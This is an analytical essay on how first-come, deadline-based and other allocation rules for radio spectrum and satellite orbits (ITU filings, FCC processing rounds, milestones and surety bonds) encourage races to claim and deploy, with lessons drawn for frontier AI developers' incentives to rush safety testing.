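# How allocation rules for scarce capacity create races: evidence from spectrum and orbits, and lessons for frontier AI

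## Scarce capacity and the two kinds of race

An allocation rule decides who may use a scarce resource, for how long and on what conditions. Governments have had such rules for radio frequencies for about a century, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio use between countries, runs worldwide rules for satellites. Comparable rules increasingly affect who gets the electricity, chips and permissions needed for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Many allocation rules favour whoever files first or builds by a deadline, which encourages people to hurry and can make their work worse.

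### Why spectrum and orbits run short

Radio spectrum is the range of electromagnetic frequencies, from 9 kilohertz to 300 gigahertz, that carries broadcasts, phone calls and satellite links. Using a frequency does not use it up, but two transmitters on the same frequency in the same place can interfere, garbling each other's signals. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2005), a report by auditors who work for the US Congress, describes worry about interference as a driving force behind spectrum management. It also cites a four-day measurement in New York City that found only 13 per cent of the spectrum between 30 megahertz and 2.9 gigahertz in use at one time or another. Part of the shortage was therefore a lack of permission to use spectrum, because regulators had already given out most of the usable frequencies and much of what they had given out lay idle.

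Satellites complicate this because they move. Companies that sell broadband from low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 kilometres above the ground, share their frequencies, whereas mobile operators usually hold exclusive ones. Roberts (2026) explains in *Spectrum Sharing Among Broadband LEO Mega-Constellations* that interference is worst when satellites from two companies line up as seen from a customer's dish, because the dish cannot then reject one signal without rejecting the other. Under one set of assumptions, Roberts calculates that the customer needs 8.1 degrees of sky between the wanted satellite and a single interfering one, and 27 degrees when twenty interfere. An operator that knows where a rival's satellites are can often switch the customer to another of its own. In one study that Roberts cites, this alone kept interference within the rules and preserved more than 95 per cent of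 link capacity. How many systems fit into a band depends a good deal on how well their owners coordinate.

Orbits also fill up physically. About 15,000 satellites circle the Earth, and companies and countries plan nearly two million (O'Callaghan, 2026, *If millions of satellites launch to space, is chaos the inevitable outcome?*). A 2022 estimate found room for 12.6 million spacecraft between 200 and 900 kilometres up, provided they flew in almost perfect order. But the practical limit depends on how often hardware fails, how reliably satellites avoid one another and how fast atmospheric drag clears the wreckage. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) reports that every satellite in busy orbits must already act regularly to reduce the risk of collision.

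*An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if satellites stopped all manoeuvres, a possible collision would follow within 5.5 days on average as of June 2025, compared with 164 days in 2018. The paper counts any pass within 10 metres between two satellites as a possible collision. A narrower definition would lengthen both periods, but the trend would stay the same.

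Frontier AI has its own scarce inputs. An AI data centre is a large load, meaning a very big electricity customer, and a grid can connect only so many of these before it needs new lines and power stations. Compute, the chips and chip time used to train and run AI models, is scarce because chip factories cannot expand overnight. No physical limit makes permission to release a model scarce, but it becomes scarce if a government caps the number of licences or if its reviewers can examine only a few applications at once. AI and orbit have also begun to overlap. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, approved SpaceX's plan for a million satellites that would form data centres in space (Jewett, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX’s 1-Million Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*).

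### Five kinds of allocation rule

Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, lists four methods the United States has used to assign radio licences since 1912: priority for whoever was already using a frequency, comparative hearings from 1927, lotteries from 1984 and auctions from 1994. Science funders use a fifth method, the merit call.

A queue, or first come, first served, gives priority to whoever applied earliest. Its effects depend heavily on what an applicant must do to count as early. American broadcasters in the 1920s had to be using the frequency. Hazlett cites research, some of it Hazlett's own, that finds this rule well suited to settling property rights before Congress legislated. For satellite systems, the ITU ranks claims by the date a filing arrives, so an applicant can get a place in line with paperwork alone.

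A comparative hearing is a contest, somewhat like a court case, in which the regulator weighs rival applicants against published criteria. It rewards persuasion and generous promises. In *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (2001), Kwerel and Strack, two FCC staff members, argue for their agency's switch to auctions. They point to the money that applicants spent on lawyers, engineers and lobbying, most of it useless to the public. A columnist in the trade paper RCR Wireless recalled that the FCC awarded the Los Angeles cellular licence to an applicant because it proposed 24 cells and a competitor proposed 23.

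Lotteries reward filing more applications. The FCC allowed one entry per citizen per market for its cellular licences and required proof that each entrant could finance and build a network. Firms known as application mills produced this proof in bulk. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for some 1,400 licences, and Hazlett estimates the waste at between $500 million and $1 billion. Critics told GAO that years could pass before lottery winners sold their licences to companies able to build a network.

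Auctions reward willingness to pay. Kwerel and Strack stress that the money goes to the treasury, where it can still do some good, instead of being wasted in the contest. Auctions were also quicker, taking 233 days from application to award, against 412 for lotteries and 720 for hearings, the FCC told Congress, according to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. But a high bid reflects expected profit, which does not guarantee careful work, and opponents of exclusive licences warned GAO that a company might buy spectrum just to keep it from a competitor. It is less clear whether paying for a licence changes how fast the winner builds. GAO found little or no effect, but its expert panel was split. Eight members thought that auctions raise investment, seven that they lower it and five that they do neither.

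In a merit call, applicants submit proposals by a set date, and a panel scores them and gives the resource to the best. Public supercomputing centres commonly allocate machine time this way. The method rewards a strong proposal and a good track record, and applying early brings no advantage. Like a hearing, it can favour applicants who promise more than they will deliver.

Real systems mix these types. The FCC licenses satellite constellations in processing rounds, each with an application window. Applicants in the same round have equal priority, and they rank ahead of applicants in later rounds. Filing first within a window therefore brings no advantage, but an applicant that misses the window ranks behind everyone in that round.

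### The race to claim and the race to deploy

The race to claim is competition to file or apply early, before anyone can use the resource. A queue that costs little to join encourages this race. Forrester (2026) reported in *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* that China filed for 244,000 satellites in June 2026, when between 1,300 and 1,900 Chinese-made satellites were in orbit. Anyone who later wants the same orbits and frequencies must coordinate with that filing, even if none of its satellites have been launched. Forrester thought the plan looked real, but other filings have been speculative. Roberts writes that first-come priority encouraged operators to lodge speculative filings early to secure a date. The industry calls the satellites in such filings paper satellites, because they exist in a regulatory filing and may never fly.

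The harm in this is warehousing, which means holding rights to a resource without using it or being committed to using it, while others wait. Regulators usually respond with milestones, dates by which a set share of a licensed system must be built and working. The ITU says its own milestones are partly meant to prevent warehousing, and the first requires an operator to deploy a tenth of its constellation.

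The race to deploy is competition to build by a deadline in order to keep a claim. A company that holds rights with no deadline builds when building is worth the money. A company with a deadline must also weigh what it would forfeit by waiting, which includes every later use of the claim as well as this year's project. A project that loses money by itself can therefore be worth building. Because meeting the deadline is enough to keep the claim, the cheapest version that qualifies may serve as well as a good one. Building the least that satisfies a rule, with little real use, is called token deployment.

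Economists have measured the effect in natural gas, where landowners lease drilling rights with an expiry date. *Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development* (Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis, 2024) studies the Louisiana part of the Haynesville Shale. A firm typically has three to ten years to drill one producing well, or the lease ends. If it drills one, it keeps the lease for as long as gas flows and may add more wells whenever it likes. Drilling bunched in the months just before expiry. Many leases had a single well, drilled at the last moment, and the economists' model implies that some of these wells were expected to lose money from the start. *Drilling Activity in the Months Around Lease Expiration*, a summary from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, shows that where a lease included a two-year extension, the bunching came at the end of the extension instead, which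 is strong evidence that the deadline caused it.

In Herrnstadt and colleagues' model, a drilling deadline can help when something else is delaying useful work. Landowners in the area take a royalty, typically 20 to 25 per cent of revenue, and this tax on output makes firms drill later than would be best for firm and landowner together. A deadline makes them drill sooner. It recovered 7.3 per cent of the value that a 25 per cent royalty destroyed, and 42.6 per cent in a variant where each lease had room for only one well and output did not depend on how much water the firm pumped in. With no royalty, the deadline reduced total value. A deadline also helps less when one token well secures the right to many others, and some landowners now write leases that stop a firm from holding a large area with a single well. The economists think that similar reasoning may apply to build-out requirements,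 the milestones in mobile licences, which usually set a share of people or land to be covered.

### When rushing pays

A company deciding whether to hurry faces a comparison that fits on one line. Rushing pays when

Δp × V > s × H

where Δp is the added chance of securing the resource, V is the value of the resource to the company, H is the total harm from poor quality, and s is the share of that harm that the company itself bears.

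Suppose that a licence is worth $100 million to a company, and that skipping six months of tests raises its chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent. The expected gain from skipping them is 0.2 × 100, or $20 million. Suppose also that the untested product will do $60 million of damage on average, and that the company bears a quarter of this through refunds, repairs and lost customers. Its share is 0.25 × 60, or $15 million, which is less than the gain, so it skips the tests. If it bore half of the damage instead, its share would be $30 million, and it would do the tests.

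If the company rushes, other people bear the remaining $45 million. The company's $20 million may not be a gain to society either, because a rival with equally good plans for the licence loses the same amount.

The rival can make the same calculation. If both companies rush, each again has an even chance of winning the licence, but neither wants to stop alone because its chance would fall to 30 per cent. Each can then expect $35 million, which is $50 million from the licence minus $15 million of damage. If both had held back, each could have expected the full $50 million. Formal models of AI safety races include other factors, such as the number of rivals and what each knows about the others' progress.

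Gas leases show that a firm may rush even when it pays for all the damage. The firm bears the whole loss on a bad well, so s is 1. But Δp is also close to 1, because without a well the lease lapses and the landowner can sign with someone else. The firm drills whenever the later wells are worth more than the loss on the first.

### What counts as a poor-quality deployment

H is usually the hardest of the four quantities to observe. Researchers have to look for outward signs, each of which has innocent explanations. They need to compare what an operator built with what it would have built without the race.

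| Sign | What to look for | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in service | Equipment or models that break or misbehave after launch more often than similar ones | New technology fails often even without haste |
| Early replacement | Equipment that its owner retires well before the end of its planned life | Better or cheaper hardware can make a short life sensible |
| Few users | A network that meets its milestone and carries little traffic | Demand may need time to grow |
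| Skipped testing | Trials that the developer shortened or dropped from its own plan | Earlier results may have made a test pointless |
| Risk put on others | Danger to people or firms with no say in the decision | Careful projects can be dangerous too, if they are large |

A licensing process may not count the risk that an operator puts on others. The US and most other countries ask satellite operators for a debris plan, but regulators tend to judge the danger from one satellite and neglect the total across a fleet, according to *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (Lewis, 2026). For 16 planned or existing constellations, Lewis calculated the size beyond which a fleet's own break-ups would make the debris around it multiply. Nine exceeded that size after plausible adjustments to the satellite designs. Six fleets, including SpaceX's million-satellite fleet, may set off unlimited growth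 in debris. The calculation understates the danger in one respect, because it places each fleet in an otherwise empty orbit. It also covers an unlimited time, so it is of little use for predicting the next decade.

One of Lewis's results links this danger to early replacement. If the operator Eutelsat merged its OneWeb and Next constellations, the combined fleet would cross the threshold for runaway debris if its satellites served five years, but stay below it if they served eight. These plans may not have resulted from haste, but the calculation does show that an operator can satisfy its regulator while leaving others with a large part of H.

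### Why frontier AI raises the stakes

A gas firm that drills a bad well pays for the well. A developer that cuts short the safety tests on a frontier model may harm people who never bought its product, such as the customers of a hospital or bank that an attacker hacked with the model's help. The developer might lose some business and face lawsuits, but the people harmed would bear much of the damage. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so once the total harm H is large enough, the developer's share of it, s, shrinks as H grows.

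Suppose the licence and the 20-point gain in the chance of winning it are the same, and the expected damage from rushing is $1 billion, of which the company bears 1 per cent. The company rushes because its expected gain is $20 million and its share of the expected damage is only $10 million. Other people bear the remaining $990 million.

A visible accident, however, could wreck a developer's reputation or lead to strict regulation, and the company's leaders may care about strangers for their own sake. Delay also harms people if the model would have been useful to them. But the allocation rule works mainly through Δp, and a government that gave its approvals to the first few applicants would make developers lose more by waiting, in an industry where they may bear only a small part of the harm.

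## Priority by filing date in orbit and spectrum

A satellite operator must file with the ITU through its government. The date the ITU receives the filing determines which other operators it must negotiate with and which must negotiate with it. A filing costs little and can remain valid for seven years before anyone launches a satellite. The ITU's queue therefore shows how a race to claim orbits and spectrum develops when almost anyone can afford to enter.

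### From filing to recorded right

According to the ITU's guide to its rules for space services, a government begins by sending the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau a description of the planned network, including its orbits and frequencies. The Bureau publishes the description so that other governments can check whether the network might interfere with theirs.

Governments then negotiate about interference, a step the ITU calls coordination. The filing government must seek agreement from every government with an earlier network in the same band if either network could interfere with the other. A network counts as earlier if the Bureau received its technical details first. The other governments have four months to agree or to send technical reasons for disagreeing.

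Once coordination is complete, the government notifies the Bureau of the frequencies, which the Bureau enters in the Master International Frequency Register. Other countries must then take them into account when they assign their own. If talks with an earlier filer fail, the Bureau can in some cases record the later filer's frequencies under special conditions.

The government has seven years from the filing date to finish all this. The operator must also bring the frequencies into use by then, which means operating at least one satellite. The Bureau cancels filings that miss the deadline.

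Filing early is valuable because priority does not depend on having satellites. Suppose operator A files in January and operator B files in March for the same frequencies. B must seek A's agreement even if B's satellites are ready for launch and A has only its filing. The ITU's rules require both sides to make every effort to settle their difficulties, and the guide expresses the hope that the earlier filer will make concessions. But A can wait for an agreement, while B may not be able to.

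Operators also benefit from filing for large constellations. A filing that covers many altitudes and orbits lets the operator choose among many designs later, and the operator can launch fewer satellites than it filed for. The main drawback is that the ITU sets its milestones as a share of the number filed, so a larger claim is harder to keep in full.

A filing costs little at the start. The ITU cannot charge more than the actual cost of processing, and each member state can choose one filing a year to be free of charge. A filing therefore works like a financial option, in which the holder pays a small sum now for the right to decide later.

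Hundreds of these options appear to be open at once. The ITU's *Application of Nos. 11.44/11.44.1 of the Radio Regulations* (2025), a warning the Bureau sent to governments that December, lists 280 satellite networks whose seven years would end in the second half of 2026. The Bureau had apparently received no notification for 208 of them. Their governments still had six to twelve months, so many of the 208 may have survived. France had filed for 21 of the 208, all geostationary positions, within nine days in July 2019.

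The filing dates on the list also show governments hurrying. Thirty-eight of the 280 filings, from seven countries, arrived on 23 November 2019, the day after the ITU's World Radiocommunication Conference closed. These conferences revise the rules on satellite frequencies every few years, so some governments probably had filings ready for the first day after the changes.

### Tonga and the geostationary queue

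Speculative filing first became a problem in geostationary orbit, a ring about 36,000 kilometres above the equator where a satellite appears stationary from the ground. Satellites there that use the same frequencies must be spaced apart. At the two-degree spacing the FCC presumes safe, the ring has 180 positions, and only some of them overlook large markets.

Tonga, a Pacific kingdom with no satellites of its own, approved a company called Tongasat in 1988 to file for orbital positions, according to a presentation published by the ITU. In March 1990 Tonga registered claims to sixteen positions, which were among the most valuable still empty, and Tongasat began leasing positions to foreign satellite companies. Gibraltar, Papua New Guinea and Bermuda also filed on behalf of companies, according to Via Satellite's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003).

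Whether this was abuse depends on what one thinks the queue is for. Tonga had no use for sixteen positions and charged companies that did. But a country without a space industry would otherwise have had little share in a resource to which the ITU's constitution calls for equitable access. In some bands, the ITU avoids the problem with plans that reserve a geostationary position and some spectrum for every country, however late it is ready to use them.

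In the bands where the queue remained, governments responded with paperwork and fees. In 1997 they adopted due-diligence rules, which require a government to name the companies building and launching the satellite and give the dates of both contracts. If the government does not provide this information, the Bureau cancels the filing. The rules cover only some services and bands. The information is due only around the end of the seven years, so a speculator can make a claim without a real contract and needs one only to keep the claim after that.

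The ITU charges fees for filings received after 7 November 1998. *One million (paper) satellites*, a 2023 study in *Science* by Falle, Wright and colleagues, reports that the fees eventually helped curb speculative geostationary filings. But member states rejected proposals for fees designed to discourage over-filing, and an expert group told the ITU in 2025 that charges should still reflect the cost of processing. A fee set this way does not depend on the value of a place in the queue or on the number of later operators who must negotiate around it.

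### A million satellites on paper

The race then moved to low Earth orbit. Since 2011, the ITU has received filings for constellations of hundreds or thousands of satellites. In 2015, the backers of five constellations, including OneWeb and SpaceX, filed within months of one another.

Falle and colleagues counted the constellations of ten or more satellites filed with the ITU from 2017 through 2022. They used the ITU's "as received" database, which lists filings before the Bureau has examined them, and tried to remove repeated filings for the same satellites. More than 300 constellations remained, totaling over one million satellites, more than 115 times the number then operating. Eight of the constellations had over 10,000 satellites each.

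The largest filing was Cinnamon-937, a constellation of 337,320 satellites that Rwanda's government submitted in September 2021. Media reports linked it to E-Space, a French company founded by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler. In June 2023 France filed for another E-Space constellation, of 116,640 satellites, which left the true size of the company's plans unclear. Cinnamon-937 makes up roughly a third of the million satellites in filings, though few people take its size literally. Without it, the total would still be many times the number of satellites in orbit.

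Falle and colleagues think that most of the filed satellites will probably never fly. They suggest that companies may file anyway to impress investors, to sell their spectrum rights, or to hold spectrum until they have the technology, customers or money they need. They also point out that honest projects fail for lack of funds or because of engineering trouble. The database records what governments asked for but not their reasons, so the study is strong evidence that claims far exceed deployment and weaker evidence about how much of the excess is deliberate.

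Some filing habits look strategic. Companies can choose which government files for them. Norway, Germany and the United States all filed for SpaceX, and the United Kingdom, France and Mexico filed for OneWeb. Falle and colleagues compare this with flags of convenience in shipping, where owners register vessels in countries with light rules, but they do not accuse Rwanda or other small filers of bad faith.

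Operators also split one constellation into many filings. SpaceX submitted its second-generation Starlink system in about 22 filings. The ITU has found that some operators do this because the whole constellation would exceed the ITU's limit on the radio power a low-orbit system may direct at the receivers of geostationary satellites. Splitting also makes it harder for others to see how large a system is.

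Governments agreed on the ITU's milestones at the 2019 conference, yet more than 900,000 of the million satellites were filed afterwards. This suggests that a distant deadline only weakly deters filing, though the milestones may still have had some effect, since interest in constellations was growing quickly and nobody knows how many filings there would have been without them.

### The filings since 2022

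Tonga joined the filing queue again in October 2023, when SpaceX filed through it for a network of 29,988 satellites, as de Selding reported in *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network* (2023).

China made a much larger claim in the last week of December 2025, filing for about 203,000 satellites in roughly 14 constellations. Two of them, CTC-1 and CTC-2, have 96,714 satellites each. According to Hill's *Weekly Wrap* column for the spectrum news service PolicyTracker, the research institute behind both was registered on 30 December, one day after the applications went in.

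SpaceNews' *China files ITU paperwork for megaconstellations totaling nearly 200,000 satellites* explains that the two filings have priority dates but no regulatory standing yet, because the ITU has not yet examined them. It suggests that China may want to keep its options open and avoid being crowded out by earlier Western filings. If so, each side's large filings give the other a reason to file. The plans may be partly real, since China is already building two constellations of more than 10,000 satellites each. But the ITU's first milestone would require about 9,700 satellites for CTC-1 alone by the end of 2034, more than the 9,357 that Hill counted in SpaceX's fleet, the world's largest.

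Forrester's figure of 244,000 Chinese satellites is more likely a running total than a single new filing. Two days before Forrester's report, *申報 24.4 萬顆衛星、在軌僅千餘顆，中國遭批頻譜囤積* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, gave the same number as the sum of China's low-orbit filings at the ITU. The two very large December filings account for almost four-fifths of that total.

Worldwide totals are rougher. The ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems*, a page updated in October 2026, describes rapid growth in the number of satellites and the size of systems but gives no total. Adding the French filing for E-Space, SpaceX's filing through Tonga and China's December filings to the million satellites that Falle and colleagues counted gives about 1.35 million since 2017. This sum may count some of E-Space's plans twice, and it leaves out every other filing since 2022. *Crowded Orbits, Fading Skies*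 (Sathiaseelan, 2026) gives a figure of 1.7 million proposed satellites, but that includes applications to the FCC, among them SpaceX's million-satellite plan, so it does not measure the ITU's queue.

### Processing rounds and the race between them

In the United States, the FCC groups competing constellations into processing rounds, whose members rank equally, because in a strict queue the first constellation in a band could shut out the rest. Until 2026, a round began when one company filed a "lead application". The FCC then announced a cut-off date for competing applications, recently 90 days away. The lead applicant could take its time preparing, while its rivals had to plan a constellation and apply by the cut-off or rank behind the round's members.

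The FCC observed in 2003 that a cut-off date can create a sense of scarcity, because applicants fear that they will have no other chance. Its *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), an order adopted on 22 July, acknowledges that recent rounds did not reduce the number of applications filed out of this fear. The order replaces those rounds with an annual window, open from 1 January to 31 October, for the bands that broadband constellations use most. The first window is due in 2027. Operators that choose not to join a round have no priority and must avoid hampering both existing and future systems.

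If operators in the same FCC round cannot agree on how to share spectrum, they must split it equally whenever their satellites would otherwise interfere too much, regardless of constellation size. SpaceX told the FCC that a system with 200 satellites gets the same share as one with 10,000. An applicant therefore has less reason to inflate its satellite count than at the ITU, though a small system that exists only on paper can still take a full share from a real one.

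Companies still race to get into an earlier round. A system from the 2028 round must reach agreement with the systems already operating from the 2027 round, or show that it will cut their data throughput by no more than 3 per cent and their availability by no more than 0.4 percentage points. This protection lasts ten years, after which the rounds share spectrum equally. A company whose design is unfinished in late October can thus gain years of priority by filing it anyway. The FCC has tried to make this risky. It may dismiss an incomplete application, and one that needs major changes may drop into a later round.

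The new system still does little to keep out speculators. SpaceX warned that it would bring a "barrage of speculative applications" every year. The FCC disagreed, but accepted that a longer, regular window could attract more weak applications. It concluded that rounds are "ill-suited" to deterring paper systems, and relies on milestones and a $10 million surety bond instead.

American rounds cannot end the international race either. The same order lets companies make ITU filings through the United States without applying for an American satellite licence. The FCC's stated reason is that other governments commonly allow this. American applicants will have less reason to hurry at home, but they will be able to join the ITU queue more easily.

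### How a race can consume the prize

The cellular lotteries of the 1980s show that removing the reward for speed can still attract many applications. Every valid entry had the same chance, so applicants did not need to be early or have the best plan. With application mills supplying the paperwork, the FCC received about 285 applications for each licence.

Hazlett's estimate of the total waste is $1,250 to $2,500 per application. At that cost, an applicant with one chance in 285 would break even if a licence were worth roughly $360,000 to $710,000. Applicants did not need to know how to run a telephone network, since winners could sell their licences. The lottery replaced the race to be first with a contest to submit the most applications.

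Economists call the general problem rent dissipation. If a rule hands out something worth more than it costs to obtain, people will spend money trying to get it until the expected gain is gone. They might buy lottery tickets or, if the rule rewards whoever is first, spend the money on being early.

Suppose a licence will be worth $100 million when it becomes useful in year 30, and whoever claims it earlier must spend $5 million a year to keep the claim until then, ignoring interest. If only one company wanted the licence, it would claim it in year 30 and gain the full $100 million. With rivals, one company would claim it in year 29 to gain $95 million, another would claim it in year 28 to gain $90 million, and so on back to year 10, when 20 years of holding costs would use up the entire $100 million. The winner would then gain nothing, and neither would society if the spending produced nothing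 useful.

The loss is smaller when the rivals are unequal. If one company can hold the claim for $3 million a year while the others need $5 million, it only has to claim just before year 10, when the others would break even. It spends $60 million and comes out $40 million ahead. A limit on how early anyone may claim also reduces the loss. A seven-year limit would cap holding costs at $35 million, but every rival would then file on the first permitted day, and the rule would need another way to choose between them.

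How much society loses also depends on what a claimant has to do to get priority. American broadcasters in the 1920s could win it only by using a frequency, so at least part of what they spent gave people something to listen to. At the ITU, holding a claim costs almost nothing in the early years, so applicants probably waste little of their own money. The loss falls more on later operators, who must negotiate over systems that may never exist.

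### The case for queues

Queues have survived despite all this because they are simple, predictable and hard to corrupt. Every applicant can check the order of arrival. Nobody has to judge whose constellation is better, which would be particularly awkward for the ITU, whose 193 member states include the United States and China. A small country's filing also has the same standing as a large one's. The ITU argues that first come, first served fills gaps in the orbit as needs arise, provided that governments file only for what they need.

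Predictability was at issue in the FCC's 2026 reform. The agency had proposed to assign each system to a round by the date it granted the licence. Operators objected. The satellite company SES pointed out that they would not know which systems they had to protect until much later in the process, and Amazon argued that rivals would have an incentive to oppose an application merely to delay it into a later round. The FCC agreed and kept the filing date, which agency delays and competitors' objections cannot change.

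The FCC also kept a first-come, first-served queue for geostationary satellites. An operator that takes one geostationary position leaves others for the next applicant, whereas the first constellation in low orbit could block an entire band. A queue does the least harm when the resource comes in many separate pieces and each applicant takes only what it will use.

The ITU's queue often fails the second condition, which weakens the claim that it is predictable. A new applicant can look up who is ahead of it but cannot know which of them will launch. Hill notes that it may take a decade to tell whether a constellation is realistic, and that an applicant could in theory hold spectrum for up to 14 years.

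## How satellite deployment deadlines work

Regulators rely mainly on deployment milestones to tell which planned constellations are actually being built. The ITU and the FCC count their deadlines from different dates and impose different penalties for missing them. The FCC changed its penalties in a July 2026 order.

### One satellite for a whole constellation

For the main commercial services outside geostationary orbit, an operator can bring a constellation of any size into use with one satellite in one orbital plane, according to *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems* (Zhang, 2022), a presentation from the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau.

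A public list kept by the ITU shows how often operators have relied on this. In April 2025 it had 29 entries, ten of which had only one satellite in orbit. Those ten entries were for 11,970 satellites in total, and the largest, a French filing, was for 5,538. Some entries may describe the same constellation. The counts come from reports that governments submit at each deadline, so some operators may have launched more since. Launching one satellite proves that an operator can reach orbit, but it is weak evidence that the operator will launch the rest.

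In 2019 governments adopted deployment milestones in the ITU's Resolution 35. An operator must have 10 per cent of its constellation in orbit nine years after filing, 50 per cent after 12 years and all of it after 14. These deadlines fall two, five and seven years after the seven-year limit. The resolution covers only certain frequency bands and services. The ITU says one aim is to keep the international register reasonably close to what is in orbit.

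An operator that misses a deployment milestone keeps part of its claim. According to Amazon's summary of the rule for the FCC, the ITU cuts the constellation to ten times the number of satellites in orbit at the first milestone, twice the number at the second, and the number actually in orbit at the last. An operator that filed for 3,000 satellites and has 100 in orbit at the first milestone can therefore keep 1,000.

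Because these multiples are the inverses of the percentages, a company loses very little by exaggerating. Suppose it wants 1,000 satellites. If it files for 1,000, it needs 100 in orbit at the first milestone, 500 at the second and 1,000 at the last. If it files for 10,000 and launches on the same schedule, the ITU cuts its claim to 1,000 at the first milestone, and the company then meets the other two. It still gets the constellation it wanted, and for nine years it also had the option of building one ten times as large.

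The cuts also have exceptions. Liechtenstein filed for two systems of 288 satellites each, and both missed the first milestone with one satellite in orbit. An exception applied, according to the ITU's list, which still showed all 288 satellites for each system. Governments revised the resolution in 2023, adding rules for changes in the number of satellites after an operator has completed its milestones.

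### The FCC's deadlines before 2026

The FCC counts its deadlines from the date it grants the licence. Under Part 25, its older satellite rules, a constellation operator had six years to get half of its satellites working in orbit and nine years to finish. Before 2017, it had six years for all of them.

According to *When the Assembly Line Breaks Down* (Dunstan 2026), a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, the FCC wanted its 2017 rule to be simple to administer and to discourage "oversized, unrealistic constellations", even from applicants that would eventually offer a substantial service. The only large constellation the agency had licensed by then was Teledesic, which planned 840 satellites, reduced the plan to 288, and gave up its licence in 2003 after launching one test satellite.

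An operator that missed the six-year date lost permission for every satellite it had not launched. To add more later, it had to apply for a change to its licence and show that the extra satellites would not worsen interference for other operators, including some that had applied after it. It also forfeited a surety bond, which the FCC calculated with the formula

A = $1,000,000 + $4,000,000 × D / 2,192

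where A is the amount of the bond and D is the number of days since the FCC granted the licence, up to a maximum of 2,192, or six years. The bond therefore stood at $1 million on the first day, $3 million after three years and $5 million after six. An operator that met the six-year date no longer needed a bond, as the FCC (2026) explained in an order on Amazon's constellation.

A company that gave up its licence early lost less, because each year it waited added about $670,000 to the amount it owed. The FCC hoped this would persuade companies with failing plans to hand back their licences. In 2026 it concluded that the rising bond had not done this particularly well, and that the low starting amount had made speculative applications cheaper.

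### Two tracks under the 2026 rules

Under the new rules, called Part 100, a company that wants priority in a processing round must accept short deadlines and post a bond. A company that gives up that priority needs no bond and gets the ITU's longer deadlines, counted from the date of its licence.

| | In a processing round | Outside a processing round |
|---|---|---|
| First satellite | No separate date | 7 years |
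| 10 per cent in orbit | No separate date | 9 years |
| 50 per cent in orbit | 6 years | 12 years |
| 100 per cent in orbit | 9 years | 14 years |
| Surety bond | $10 million at first | None |
| Penalty for missing the 50 per cent date | The system moves to a later round | The operator loses its unlaunched satellites |
| Penalty for missing the final date | The operator loses its unlaunched satellites and may lose its remaining bond | The operator loses its unlaunched satellites |

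The bond starts at the same amount for every system and shrinks as satellites reach orbit. The formula is

B = $10,000,000 − $10,000,000 × D / (0.9 × A)

where B is the bond, D is now the number of satellites deployed and A is the number authorised. The bond reaches zero when 90 per cent of the constellation is in orbit. An operator that stops there gives up the last tenth of its satellites but pays nothing. If it has only 80 per cent in orbit at the nine-year date, it forfeits about $1.1 million.

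The largest change is to what happens when an operator misses the six-year deadline. The operator keeps permission for its full constellation, but the whole system moves to the processing round open on that date. In the FCC's example, a system in the 2027 round receives its licence on 1 July 2027, misses its deadline on 30 June 2033 and joins the 2033 round. Systems from the 2028 to 2032 rounds, which used to rank behind it, now rank ahead. The operator can keep operating and launching satellites, but they must not interfere with those systems until it reaches agreements with their operators or shows that its signals are compatible with theirs. If it has no working satellite on the six-year date, the FCC cancels the licence and the operator forfeits its bond.

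The FCC describes the result as what would happen if it had capped the system and the operator had immediately reapplied. The penalty is milder in one respect, because the ten years during which the system must protect earlier rounds still count from its original round. The system in the example would have only about four years left.

### One constellation under three penalties

Suppose a company has permission for 3,000 satellites and met the ITU's first milestone, but has 600 in orbit on the date when it should have 1,500.

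| Rule | When the 50 per cent date falls | Satellites it may still operate | Effect on the bond | Effect on priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU, Resolution 35 | 12 years after filing | 1,200 | No bond | Keeps its filing date |
| FCC, Part 25 | 6 years after the licence | 600 | Forfeits $5 million | Keeps its round for the 600 |
| FCC, Part 100, in a round | 6 years after the licence | 3,000 | $7.78 million remains at risk | Moves to a later round |

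The ITU would limit the company to twice the 600 satellites it has in orbit, or 1,200. Under Part 25 the company keeps only the 600, which may be too few to serve its customers. Under Part 100 the 600 satellites have reduced the $10 million bond by 600/2,700, or $2.22 million, and the company has three more years to launch the other 2,400. If it launches no more, at the nine-year date it loses the remaining $7.78 million and its authorization for the unlaunched satellites. Outside a processing round, Part 100 would also limit the company to its 600 satellites, but only after twelve years.

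The rules also differ in how much they reward a last-minute launch. If the company had 1,499 satellites in orbit the day before the deadline, launching one more under Part 25 would save its permission for another 1,500, as well as $5 million. The ITU would let the company keep permission for 2,998 satellites even if it launched no more. Under Part 100, the extra satellite would save the company's place in its round, which could be very valuable, but the constellation would survive without it. The 2026 change therefore weakened the incentive to launch a hurried or unfinished satellite just before the six-year deadline, though the FCC still withdraws permission for any satellites not launched by the nine-year deadline.

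The FCC penalizes exaggeration more heavily than the ITU does. Suppose a company wants 1,000 satellites, claims 10,000 and has 500 in orbit after six years. Under Part 25, it would be limited to 500 and lose its bond, whereas it would have met the deadline if it had claimed only 1,000. In a round under Part 100, it would lose its place in that round. If it had 1,000 in orbit after nine years, it would also forfeit $8.89 million, because it would have only 1,000 of the 9,000 satellites needed to clear the bond.

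Each of these rules counts satellites that operate in their assigned orbits, however few customers they serve, which leaves room for token deployment.

### The bond and the price of a constellation

The bond is tiny for a company that is really building. Amazon has committed at least $10 billion to its broadband constellation, Amazon Leo, according to Finviz's *Amazon Seeks More Time From FCC for Starlink Rival Leo Satellite Rollout*. That is at least $3.1 million for each of the 3,232 satellites it has permission to launch. A $10 million bond would be a tenth of one per cent of the total, and each satellite launched would reduce it by about $3,400. The FCC expects the shrinking bond to make operators build more quickly, but a saving of that size could hardly affect Amazon's launch schedule.

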